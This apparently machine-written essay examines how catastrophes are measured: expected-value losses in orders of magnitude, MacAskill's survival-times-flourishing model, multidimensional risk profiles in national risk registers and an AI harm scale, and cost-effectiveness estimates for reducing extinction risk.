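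The obvious method is ordinary conditional probability, which considers only the possibilities in which the event happens. Greaves tests it with a case she calls "secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. The question is whether it would be an existential catastrophe if everyone else found out.

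Suppose the public evidence supports a 90% chance that the regime will fall. If its fall would restore a future worth 1 and a permanent regime would be worth 0, the expected value is 0.9. Finding proof of the secret technology might reduce the chance of recovery to 1%. With ordinary conditional probability, the expected value after the discovery is 0.01, a loss of 1.95 orders of magnitude. But people have only learned of a disaster that had already happened, and the regime is no stronger than it was before the discovery.

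Greaves therefore prefers "counterfactual imaging", a method from decision theory. We suppose that the discovery happened, but hold fixed the facts that it doesn't cause. To do this, we move the probability of each possibility in which people learn nothing to similar ones in which they find the evidence. If the dictators had the technology before, they still have it. If they didn't, they still don't, and the evidence people found is convincing but false. The chance of recovery stays at 90%, so the loss from the discovery is zero.

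The result still depends on how the analyst describes an event. A takeover that will never end is clearly an existential catastrophe. But if the analyst describes the same event only as "a takeover", and the evidence supports a 90% chance of recovery, the expected loss is 10% of the future's value, or about 0.05 orders of magnitude.

Objective chances would avoid this difficulty, because the regime's real chance of falling could be close to zero whatever people believed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had such probabilities in mind. Greaves takes the idea seriously, but it isn't clear which science would determine the chances. If physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1, so no event could change the expected value. Sciences of human behaviour might allow chances between 0 and 1, such as the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy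 estimated at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because they don't require a choice among these sciences, but considers the question open.

### A dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape

Greaves gives a more precise version of the escape case, in which a world dictatorship will probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If the regime has no value and escape would restore all of the earlier expected value, 1% of that value remains, a loss of two orders of magnitude and well above both of her thresholds.

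The score depends heavily on what life under the regime is worth. In the table, all values are percentages of the future's expected value before the takeover.

| Value of the regime if it lasts | Expected value after the takeover | Drop compared with extinction | Order-of-magnitude loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 2 |
| −1% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 4 |
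| −2% | −0.98% | 100.98% | undefined |

In the first two rows, the small chance of escape is just enough to keep the takeover below one of Greaves's thresholds. In the last two rows, life under the regime is worse than extinction. As the regime's value falls from 0 to −2%, the drop in expected value barely changes, but the order-of-magnitude loss rises from 2 to 4 and then becomes undefined.

These philosophers also want to measure futures worse than extinction. Bostrom imagined one powerful being reshaping the world into something "worse than worthless". Greaves counts any event that is nearly as bad as extinction, or worse, and her condition can handle the worse ones because a drop can exceed 100% of the benchmark. A logarithmic scale can't distinguish a future slightly worse than extinction from one filled with suffering, because it can't assign a score to either.

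Greaves's benchmark, a drop in value "close to" extinction's, identifies catastrophes only if extinction would be bad. She accepts that people who think it wouldn't be, perhaps because they expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness, would need a different benchmark.

When values stay above zero, successive losses add up, as they do for populations, because the remaining shares multiply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that if a regime takes over and the hope of escape later disappears, humanity suffers two existential catastrophes. Suppose the regime is worth nothing and the chance of escape falls from 1% to 0.01%. The takeover reduces expected value from 100% to 1%, and the later event reduces it to 0.01%. Each is a loss of 2, so the total is 4. If the chance of escape instead falls to zero, the total is infinite.

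Recoveries have negative scores. If people overthrow the regime when its chance of falling is 1%, expected value rises a hundredfold. The overthrow scores −2, which cancels the takeover's score of 2. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They suggest that the origin of life was also an existential eucatastrophe.

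But losses with equal scores can differ greatly in absolute size. In the example with two losses of 2, the takeover destroys 99% of the original value and the later event only 0.99%, a hundredth as much. Someone deciding today which to prevent would care about that difference. For people already living under the regime, though, the later event destroys 99% of the value that is still possible.

### Surviving and flourishing

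Preventing catastrophes isn't the only way to increase the value of the future. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill asks how good the future will be if humanity avoids catastrophe. His model has two factors:

value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing.

Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for a future so good that only one in 10,000 would be better.

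In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) derives the formula from the usual calculation of expected value, which adds two terms. The first is the probability of surviving multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. The second is the probability of not surviving multiplied by the value of the future in that case. The second term drops out because that value is close to zero by definition, meaning that it differs from zero by no more than 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. He also assumes that nothing we do will change the chance of surviving later centuries.

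As an illustration, MacAskill supposes that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

In orders of magnitude, the shortfall in Surviving is −log10(0.8), or 0.1, and the shortfall in Flourishing is 1. They add up to 1.1, the distance between 8% and 100%. Gains in percentage points don't add up this way. The gains from perfecting each factor alone sum to 74 points, but perfecting both gains 92, because improving the future is worth more when we are more likely to survive to see it.

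The next table applies both measures to MacAskill's other examples.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Shortfalls in orders of magnitude | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.19 and 0.30 | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.10 and 1.00 | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.02 and 1.30 | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
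| 99% | 1% | 0.004 and 2.00 | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The lower factor always has more room for improvement on both measures, but how much more depends on the measure. If the factors are 80% and 10%, the logarithmic shortfall of the lower one is about ten times that of the other, whereas the gain in value from closing it is 36 times as large. The gain in value is the right measure for comparing how much good each improvement would do.

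MacAskill's argument therefore works only if Flourishing is lower than Surviving. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. He cites estimates of about 1% and 4% for the risk of extinction this century, and Ord's 16% for all existential risks, which would put Surviving at 84%.

Another difference is that Greaves measures losses against the value we currently expect, while MacAskill measures them against the best future we could feasibly achieve. Suppose the future's expected value is 8% of the best feasible future's, and a new dictatorship reduces that to 0.5%. This destroys 94% of the current expected value, a loss of 1.2 orders of magnitude, so Greaves would call it an existential catastrophe even with *α* at 90%. But 0.5% is above the 0.1% boundary in MacAskill's model, so the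 model counts this as survival with low Flourishing. MacAskill admits that the boundary can be unintuitive, since some coups and AI takeovers fall on one side of it and some on the other.

### Why near-best futures may be a narrow target

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that the future could fall far short of the best possible one even if humanity survives and becomes rich, peaceful and free. Its example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, nature flourishes, animals hardly suffer and bargaining has replaced war.

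One of their reasons is that societies often fail to notice terrible moral mistakes. For most of history, people accepted slavery and the subjugation of women, and sometimes even the victims did. Today, farming causes intense suffering to tens of billions of animals a year. A future society might create vast numbers of conscious digital beings and treat them as property. If it gave them the vote instead, a fast-growing digital population might take control from humans, which some moral views would regard as a disaster. The writers argue that there is often no safe choice that every reasonable moral view would accept, and they don't say which policy is right in this case.

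If the value of the future is the product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, a single mistake could destroy much of that value. In a simple version of this model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so each additional one halves the average value of the future, a loss of 0.3 orders of magnitude. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while one in a thousand is worth at least 0.48.

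Forethought's essay also examines what different moral theories imply. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation confined to our galaxy would fall 10.3 orders of magnitude short of the best future, because humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies.

Other theories put a ceiling on how good the future can be, but they can still be demanding. If they add up good and bad things separately and limit each total, a small amount of suffering can greatly reduce the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars could lose more than half of the achievable value if only one part in 10^22 of the civilisation were bad.

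A nearly perfect future is easier to reach under a theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But such a theory can imply that when vast amounts of good and bad almost balance, adding one happy solar system turns a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one. The paper calls this implausible.

Many people will find one consequence of their conclusion hard to accept. They define value through gambles, so a future worth 10% of the best one is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best one with extinction otherwise. If a wonderful future is worth less than 60% of the best, we should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the wonderful future for certain. Anyone who would refuse that gamble for the common-sense utopia must value it at more than 60%, a shortfall of less than 0.22. If surviving futures were typically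 worth 60%, and Surviving remained at 80%, perfecting Flourishing would gain only 2.7 times as much as perfecting Surviving, rather than 36 times.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider people who are unsure which theory is right. Suppose the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two theories and 0.0001 on a third. With equal weight on each theory, the average is 0.53, only 0.27 orders of magnitude below the best future. But averaging this way means treating the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption and think the most demanding theory should probably have more influence.

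### Objections to the model

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, by the blogger James Brobin, objects that the multiplicative model allows only values between 0 and 1. Humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat digital minds on a huge scale, which could be worse than extinction. This is a serious problem for the model, because increasing Surviving makes the future worse when Flourishing is negative. If Flourishing were −10%, raising Surviving from 80% to 100% would lower the value of the future from −8% to −10%.

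MacAskill explicitly assumes that Flourishing is positive on average. Negative futures can lower that average. The two-factor formula still holds when they do, but logarithms can't be used if the average falls below zero. He also allows that preventing a catastrophe could sometimes be bad even when the future is good on average, because a world close to catastrophe may also be likely to produce enormous suffering.

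He gives a milder example of the same connection. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Flourishing averages 10%, but 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so preventing one saves a future with an expected Flourishing of only 1.9%. An analyst who used the average would overstate the value saved by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

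Brobin also thinks that MacAskill understates what follows from multiplying factors. With hundreds of factors, Brobin suggests, the average future might be worth 10^−20 of a near-best one, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving. In the simple version of the model, 66 factors would reduce the average to about 10^−20 of a perfect future. But the best *feasible* future also gets worse as the number of factors grows. With 66 factors, even the best outcome in 10,000 would be worth only about 10^−17 of a perfect future, so the average would be about 0.3% of that outcome, a shortfall of roughly 2.5 orders of magnitude rather than 20.

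Brobin also objects that nobody can predict how present actions will affect a future transformed by AI. For example, a treaty on the use of space might do harm if it prevented a wiser one later. MacAskill agrees that the difficulty of making progress is the strongest argument against his approach. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", his term for a state in which society keeps many options open and can work out how to reach a very good future, instead of committing to a particular ideal now.

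Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* questions what the fraction of future value lost would measure. It compares a world of people with varied, fulfilling lives to one where the same number of people all live copies of one excellent life. If only total wellbeing counts and the copied life scores slightly higher, the world of copies is better, though most people would prefer the varied one. The Cosmos essay reports that MacAskill has become troubled by this implication. In Forethought's essay, he and Moorhouse list too little variety as one of the mistakes that could make the future lose most of its value.

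## The case for describing catastrophes on several dimensions

Death tolls and estimates of lost future value both reduce a catastrophe to a single number, but events with the same number can need different responses. A burst dam and a toxic chemical might each kill 10,000 people. The flood is over within days, but the chemical may spread around the world before anyone notices the harm, then stay in soil and water for decades. Some researchers and governments therefore rate several features of a catastrophe's severity separately, such as deaths, economic damage and how long the harm lasts.

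### Six classes of risk

The social scientists Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn developed one of the best-known profiles. The German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises Germany's government, used it in a 1998 report on environmental risks. Klinke and Renn, in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, apply it to risks whose effects spread well beyond the area where the harm begins. They rate a risk by its extent of damage, its probability and six further criteria:

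- incertitude, or how uncertain the estimates of damage and probability are
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads geographically
- persistency, or how long the damage lasts
- reversibility, or whether people can restore the earlier state
- delay between the original event and the damage
- potential of mobilisation, or how much social conflict the risk is likely to provoke

In some versions they also ask whether the people who bear a risk are the ones who benefit from it.

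Klinke and Renn sort risks into six classes by their combination of ratings, and name each class after a figure from Greek myth or legend. *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks?* summarises the policy they recommend for each.

| Class | Typical profile | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Great damage, low and well-known probability | Dam failure | Risk-based |
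| Cyclops | Great damage, poorly known probability | Earthquake | Risk-based, with precautions |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both very uncertain | Runaway global warming | Precautionary |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and irreversible effects | Persistent pollutants | Precautionary |
| Cassandra | Great damage, high probability, long delay | Gradual climate change | Discursive |
| Medusa | Small risk according to experts, but great public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

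Most of the names describe what people know about the risk. A Cyclops has one eye, and the name stands for risks where we know the possible damage but not the probability. The Pythia, the priestess at Delphi, gave answers that nobody could interpret with confidence. Cassandra predicted disasters correctly, but nobody believed her.

With a risk-based strategy, regulators use estimates of damage and probability to decide how much protection is worthwhile. With a precautionary strategy, they limit a hazard before anyone can make such estimates, in case it proves serious. A discursive strategy relies on public discussion. For Cassandra risks, the aim is to persuade people to act on a danger that still seems remote, and for Medusa risks, to address fears that technical evidence alone has not settled.

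Expected damage doesn't show these differences. A dam with a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people has the same expected yearly death toll as a pollutant that kills ten people every year. Engineers can strengthen the dam at any time, but waiting to see how bad the pollutant is may make the harm permanent. The classes are less helpful for deciding which risk to tackle first, and some risks belong to several classes. Climate change is a Cassandra because its effects are delayed, but the possibility of runaway warming also makes it a Pythia.

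### How governments score risks

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of its internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* lists seven dimensions of impact: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. For each of 95 risks and scenarios, officials consider a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. This suits emergency planning, but it makes the register a poor tool for studying human extinction.

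The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) says that officials scored each dimension from 0 to 5 in the 2023 edition, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and that the impact scale is logarithmic. A "moderate" rating means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

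The likelihood scale is roughly logarithmic too. In 2026 its dividing lines are 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the last, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude higher. Officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over five years, but the chance of a deliberate attack over only two, because such threats change faster.

The government also combines the dimensions into one overall impact score, and its method has changed. In an earlier edition, *National risk register of civil emergencies*, it scored five dimensions and took the mean. The 2026 guide describes the overall score as "driven by the most severe consequences". Suppose one disaster scores 5 for deaths and 0 on the other four dimensions, while another scores 2 on all five. The second ranks higher if officials use the mean (2 against 1), but the first ranks higher if they use the highest score (5 against 2).

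Averaging the scores also gives a rise from 1 to 2 on one dimension the same effect as a rise from 4 to 5. Because the scores are logarithmic, the second rise can add a thousand times as many deaths.

Emphasising the worst dimension keeps several mild harms from hiding an extreme one. For example, the government raised the impact score for a failure of the water supply to 5, or "catastrophic", after finding that the effects on essential services would be much greater than it had thought. But a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill also gets a 5, the highest score available, so the overall score can't show which would be worse.

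*Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, 2022), a Dutch guide from a network of research institutes and intelligence services, sets out 18 criteria under six national interests. The criteria include deaths, costs, environmental damage, and harm to democracy and to international human rights norms. Analysts rate each one from A, for limited harm, to E, for catastrophic harm.

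Some ratings combine several measurements. The next table shows the classes for losing the use or control of territory, for instance in a flood or an invasion. The area thresholds rise tenfold from one column to the next.

| Duration | Up to 100 km² | 100 to 1,000 km² | 1,000 to 10,000 km² | Over 10,000 km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 days | A | A | B | C |
| 1 to 4 weeks | A | B | C | D |
| 1 to 6 months | B | C | D | E |
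| Half a year or longer | C | D | E | E |

A flood that covers 500 km² for two weeks gets a B. Analysts raise this to a C if the area has more than 1,000 people per square kilometre, and lower it to an A if it has fewer than 250. The table also reflects a judgement about how to weigh area against duration, since losing 500 km² for eight months and losing 20,000 km² for two weeks both get a D.

Other criteria have no natural unit. To rate damage to the country's position abroad, analysts count signs such as threats against embassies, expulsions of diplomats and boycotts of Dutch goods. An event could score E for both deaths and damage to the country's position abroad, but the matching scores would not mean that the two harms are equally bad.

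Canada's government uses similar categories. According to Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants discuss each type of impact and then vote on its "order of magnitude", from limited to catastrophic. Here the phrase means a level of severity, which is not necessarily ten times the level below.

### A colour scale for extinction risks

The six-colour scale starts from probability and then takes other features of a risk into account. *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) links each colour to a level of action that other researchers had proposed, from doing nothing to reorganising the whole economy around preventing extinction.

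| Colour | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% |
| Red | 10% to 100% |
| Purple | Imminent danger |

The green, yellow and orange bands each cover two orders of magnitude. Turchin and Denkenberger think the action required rarely depends on the exact probability. For instance, an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth would call for much the same response as one with a 25% chance. They made the red band narrower to distinguish better between the most serious risks.

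Turchin and Denkenberger suggest raising a risk's rating by one colour if people need to act within about five years. The potential scale of the disaster can also raise the rating. They put the chance that a particle accelerator triggers the collapse of the universe's vacuum at far below one in 100 million, which would normally be white. They rate the risk green because future accelerators might be more dangerous and the collapse could destroy other civilisations as well as ours.

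For smaller disasters, they estimate the chance that one leads to something worse. They suggest treating a global catastrophe, with about a billion deaths, as having at least a 1% chance of causing extinction. They also estimate a 10% chance that a natural pandemic will kill 10% of humanity this century. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.1% chance of extinction, which is at the top of the yellow band, the colour they chose for natural pandemics.

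Turchin and Denkenberger left scientists to agree on how much other features of a risk, such as how easily we can prevent it, should change its colour. Two groups could therefore agree on all the facts about a risk and still give it different colours. A policymaker who sees only the colour also can't tell whether it reflects a high probability or an urgent deadline. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that a tool for communicating with policymakers has to leave out detail, and they expect it to complement more detailed classifications.

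### Six levels of harm from AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace in which analysts trace the steps that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. Assessors then choose one of six severity levels by comparing the possible harm with examples in columns for deaths, economic damage, unemployment, environmental damage, social disruption and international conflict. The table gives the two main numerical columns and the ratios between them.

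| Level | Minimum deaths | Step from previous level, in orders of magnitude | Minimum damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | – | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | 1.30 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | 1.54 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | 1.76 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | 1.94 | $35 trillion | $10 million |
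| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 2.15 | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

Wisakanto and colleagues obtained the death tolls by starting with 21, multiplying in turn by 34, 55, 89 and 144, and rounding the results. These are successive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two. Each step from one death toll to the next is therefore about 0.2 orders of magnitude larger than the step before.

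Wisakanto and colleagues widen the levels towards the top because harm from AI can cascade through society, turning a local incident into a global one. This is a plausible reason for widening them, but it doesn't explain the particular rate. They add that they chose the starting point in the sequence to produce practical levels. One drawback is that the top level includes everything from 500 million deaths to extinction, a range of 1.2 orders of magnitude.

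The other numerical columns are presented as translations of the death tolls. At most levels, one death corresponds to $10 million of damage, but at levels 4 and 6 the rate is about a tenth of that. The damage figure for level 4 may be missing a zero. At level 6, $10 million per death would give $5 quadrillion, more than forty times the world's annual output. The unemployment column has a clearer mistake. Its minimum is 12 million people out of work for a year at level 4 but only 15,000 at level 5.

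The examples also depend on comparisons that people could dispute. Level 4 includes both the Iraq War and Brexit, which hardly anyone would compare by death toll. Someone who thinks political and economic disruption matters much less than death would put them on different levels.

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that reducing an assessment to a single measure "loses critical information", so they also report risks under six headings, such as the breakdown of government and the failure of critical infrastructure. Yet for each scenario they combine severity and likelihood into one risk level from 0 to 9. A level-1 harm, with at least one death, gets a 4 if its chance is at least one in ten. A level-5 harm, with at least 3.5 million deaths, also gets a 4 if its chance is between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. At the lower limits, the expected deaths are fairly close, at 0.1 and 0.035.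 But someone who especially wants to avoid very large disasters would consider the second risk worse.

### Ranking events without weights

One event dominates another if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. People should then agree which event is worse, however much importance they attach to each dimension. The following table gives three invented disasters.

| Event | Deaths | Economic damage | Years to recover |
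|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1 million | $1 trillion | 10 |
| Earthquake | 100,000 | $100 billion | 10 |
| Radioactive contamination | 10,000 | $10 billion | 1,000 |

The pandemic dominates the earthquake because it kills more people, costs more and takes just as long to recover from. The contamination kills the fewest people and does the least economic damage, but it lasts a hundred times longer than the other two, so dominance doesn't determine where it ranks.

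To rank the contamination against the other two, someone has to decide how much a longer recovery matters. Suppose an analyst values each death at $10 million and adds the economic damage. Before counting recovery time, the totals are $11 trillion for the pandemic, $1.1 trillion for the earthquake and $110 billion for the contamination. If the analyst then adds less than $1 billion for each year of recovery, the contamination ranks last. Between $1 billion and $11 billion a year, it ranks second, and above $11 billion it is the worst of the three.

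Adding the logarithms of the three measurements doesn't avoid the problem. The pandemic then scores 6 + 12 + 1 = 19, while the earthquake and the contamination both score 17. Giving every dimension the same weight is still a judgment about how much each one matters, because it assumes that ten times fewer deaths and ten times less damage exactly make up for a recovery a hundred times longer.

Dominance also becomes less useful as the number of dimensions grows. If ratings on different dimensions were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two events dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)^*n*, where *n* is the number of dimensions. That is 25% for three dimensions, 1.6% for the seven in the British register and less than one in 100,000 for the 18 Dutch criteria. Real disasters are easier to rank than this because those that kill many people also tend to cost a lot.

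Broad categories can make ranking look easier than it is. On the scale for AI, disasters that kill 500 million and 5 billion people both reach level 6 for deaths. If the disaster with fewer deaths does more environmental damage, it appears to be worse overall, although it kills a tenth as many people.

### Open and hidden weights

Critics can fairly object that describing a catastrophe on several dimensions only postpones the choice of a single number. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* lists among the field's main difficulties that financial, physical, social and intangible harms are hard to compare, and that science alone can't settle which of them matter most.

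Defenders of profiles can reply that a single number already contains weights. An analyst who ranks disasters by deaths gives every other harm a weight of zero. Publishing the separate ratings and the weights lets other people see and change this choice. Wisakanto and colleagues' scale for AI lists damage and deaths in separate columns, so readers can divide one by the other and find the inconsistent values at levels 4 and 6, which they couldn't have done with only a combined score.

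People may not need to agree on exact weights. In the example above, suppose one official values a year of recovery at $2 billion and another at $8 billion. Both would put the pandemic first, the contamination second and the earthquake third. Their disagreement would affect the ranking only if one of them chose a value below $1 billion or above $11 billion.

Openly stated weights can still mislead, partly because the choice of dimensions affects the result. If a profile has separate entries for deaths, injuries and pressure on hospitals, an epidemic may score badly three times for much the same harm. Researchers also disagree about which dimensions to include. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes features that the European Union's code of practice for AI takes into account, including how quickly a harm happens, whether it cascades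 and whether it is reversible. Chin's own seven dimensions mostly concern how a risk arises, such as whether someone intends the harm. These can help people choose safeguards, but adding them to a severity score would give different scores to an accident and an attack with identical effects.

Many practical purposes do not require combining the dimensions into one score. The British government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as illness and the loss of essential services. A water company planning for an outage has to know how many people would lose their supply and for how long, and it cannot work out either from an overall score of 5. But a government does have to weight the dimensions when it decides which of two disasters to spend more on preventing.

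## Whether order-of-magnitude estimates can guide spending

A government or charity deciding which of two disasters to spend more on preventing has to compare what its money would achieve. The usual method is to multiply the harm each disaster would do by how much the spending would lower its probability, then divide by the cost. Analysts may know each number only to the nearest power of ten, and multiplying the numbers also multiplies their errors.

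### Bostrom's hundred million lives

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He considered lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8. Multiplying 10^16 by 10^−8 gives 10^8, so the reduction would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives.

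Bostrom called this the most conservative of his estimates. Another, which includes minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe, gives 10^52 lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Grilo points out in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024) that this arithmetic is wrong. One percent of 10^52 is 10^50, and multiplying by the 10^−20 reduction in risk gives 10^30 lives, which is 10^21 times a billion, not 10^11 times. The ten-order-of-magnitude error doesn't affect Bostrom's conclusion, because either figure far exceeds anything an ordinary charity could achieve.

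Nick Bostrom concluded that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he called "maxipok".

### The price of a year of life

Bostrom's calculation leaves out the cost of reducing the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimate the cost of saving one year of life as

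C/(N × L × R).

C is the amount spent, N the expected number of extinctions from biological causes per century, L the number of life-years each would destroy, and R the fraction by which the spending reduces the risk. They set C at $250 billion, their estimate of what it would cost over a century to bring the world's health systems up to international standards. For L they use 10^16 life-years, which is a population of ten billion lasting a million years. They assume an R of only 1%, because anyone who designed a pathogen to kill everyone would try to make it resist treatment.

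Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N in three ways. The first uses a 2008 survey of people at a conference on catastrophic risks, whose median answers were a 0.05% chance that natural pandemics would cause extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance that engineered ones would. The second starts from the yearly chance that American research on dangerous pathogens accidentally causes a pandemic, which a risk assessment put at 0.002% to 0.1%. They double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply by four to include other countries. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The third extends the power laws for terrorism and war to events that kill more than five billion people, and assumes that a tenth of these lead to extinction.

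| Basis of the estimate | N, per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $5 to $0.125 |
| Laboratory research | 1.6 × 10^−6 to 8 × 10^−5 | $1,600 to $31 |
| Power laws | 5 × 10^−5 to 1.4 × 10^−4 | $50 to $18 |

With N at 0.02, for instance, the spending saves 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01 = 2 × 10^12 life-years, at 12.5 cents each. The lowest and highest costs in the table differ by about four orders of magnitude. In the first row, the lower value of N comes from natural pandemics and the upper value from engineered ones, so the range doesn't measure uncertainty about a single risk.

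Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the same formula to calculate that preventing biological attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. Even their highest figure for preventing extinction, $1,600 per life-year, is more than a hundred times cheaper. They consider the models useful for order-of-magnitude comparisons but warn against treating them as precise measures of risk.

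These low costs per life-year depend on counting future generations fully. When they discount future benefits and costs by 5% a year, the estimate based on the survey is $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, and the one based on laboratory research is $330,000 to $16 million. They cite $100,000 as a reasonable limit for health care in rich countries, so the spending would be worthwhile by the first estimate but not by the second.

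### Thorstad's three corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such calculations overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter as much as present ones, but disputes the calculations' assumptions about risk and population.

His first correction separates period risk from cumulative risk. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, the chance of at least one extinction event in *T* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. Bostrom's cut of 10^−8 saves 10^−8 of all future lives only if it lowers the cumulative risk over ten million centuries. To have even a 10^−8 chance of surviving that long, humanity needs a risk per century that satisfies

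(1 − *r*)^10,000,000 = 10^−8,

so *r* is about 1.8 × 10^−6. Thorstad's working paper gives 1.6 × 10^−6, which would make survival about 11 times as likely as it should be. Either figure is about five orders of magnitude below the 15% to 20% that he cites as typical estimates for this century. Bostrom's calculation doesn't require today's spending to produce all of that later safety, but it does require the safety to come from somewhere.

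Thorstad's second correction adds background risk, because people saved from a pandemic this century could still die out in a nuclear war in the next. With ten billion people, each century contains 10^12 life-years, and the expected future contains about 10^12 × (1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20%, that is 4 × 10^12 life-years instead of 10^16. Let *b* be the part of *r* that comes from biological catastrophes. Cutting *b* by 1% in every century adds

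10^12 × 0.01*b*/(*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*))

life-years. Cutting it by 1% in this century alone adds

10^12 × 0.01*b*/*r*.

If *b* is 2% and *r* is 20%, the permanent cut adds about 5 billion life-years at $50 each, and the temporary cut adds one billion at $250 each. Thorstad uses $100 per life-year as a benchmark for leading health charities, based on a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bed nets save a life for about $5,000. The next table applies his formulas to all three of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's methods. In the last column, biological risk can't exceed the total risk of 1%.

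| Basis of the estimate | Original cost | 20% total risk, permanent cut | 20% total risk, cut this century only | 1% total risk, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
| Power laws | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

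The first row has $2,000 and $10,000 where Thorstad's own tables have $200 and $1,000, because he copied Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest value of N as 0.005 instead of 0.0005 but kept their cost of $5. With N at 0.005, their cost would have been $0.50. Correcting the error makes his two figures ten times higher, which strengthens his argument.

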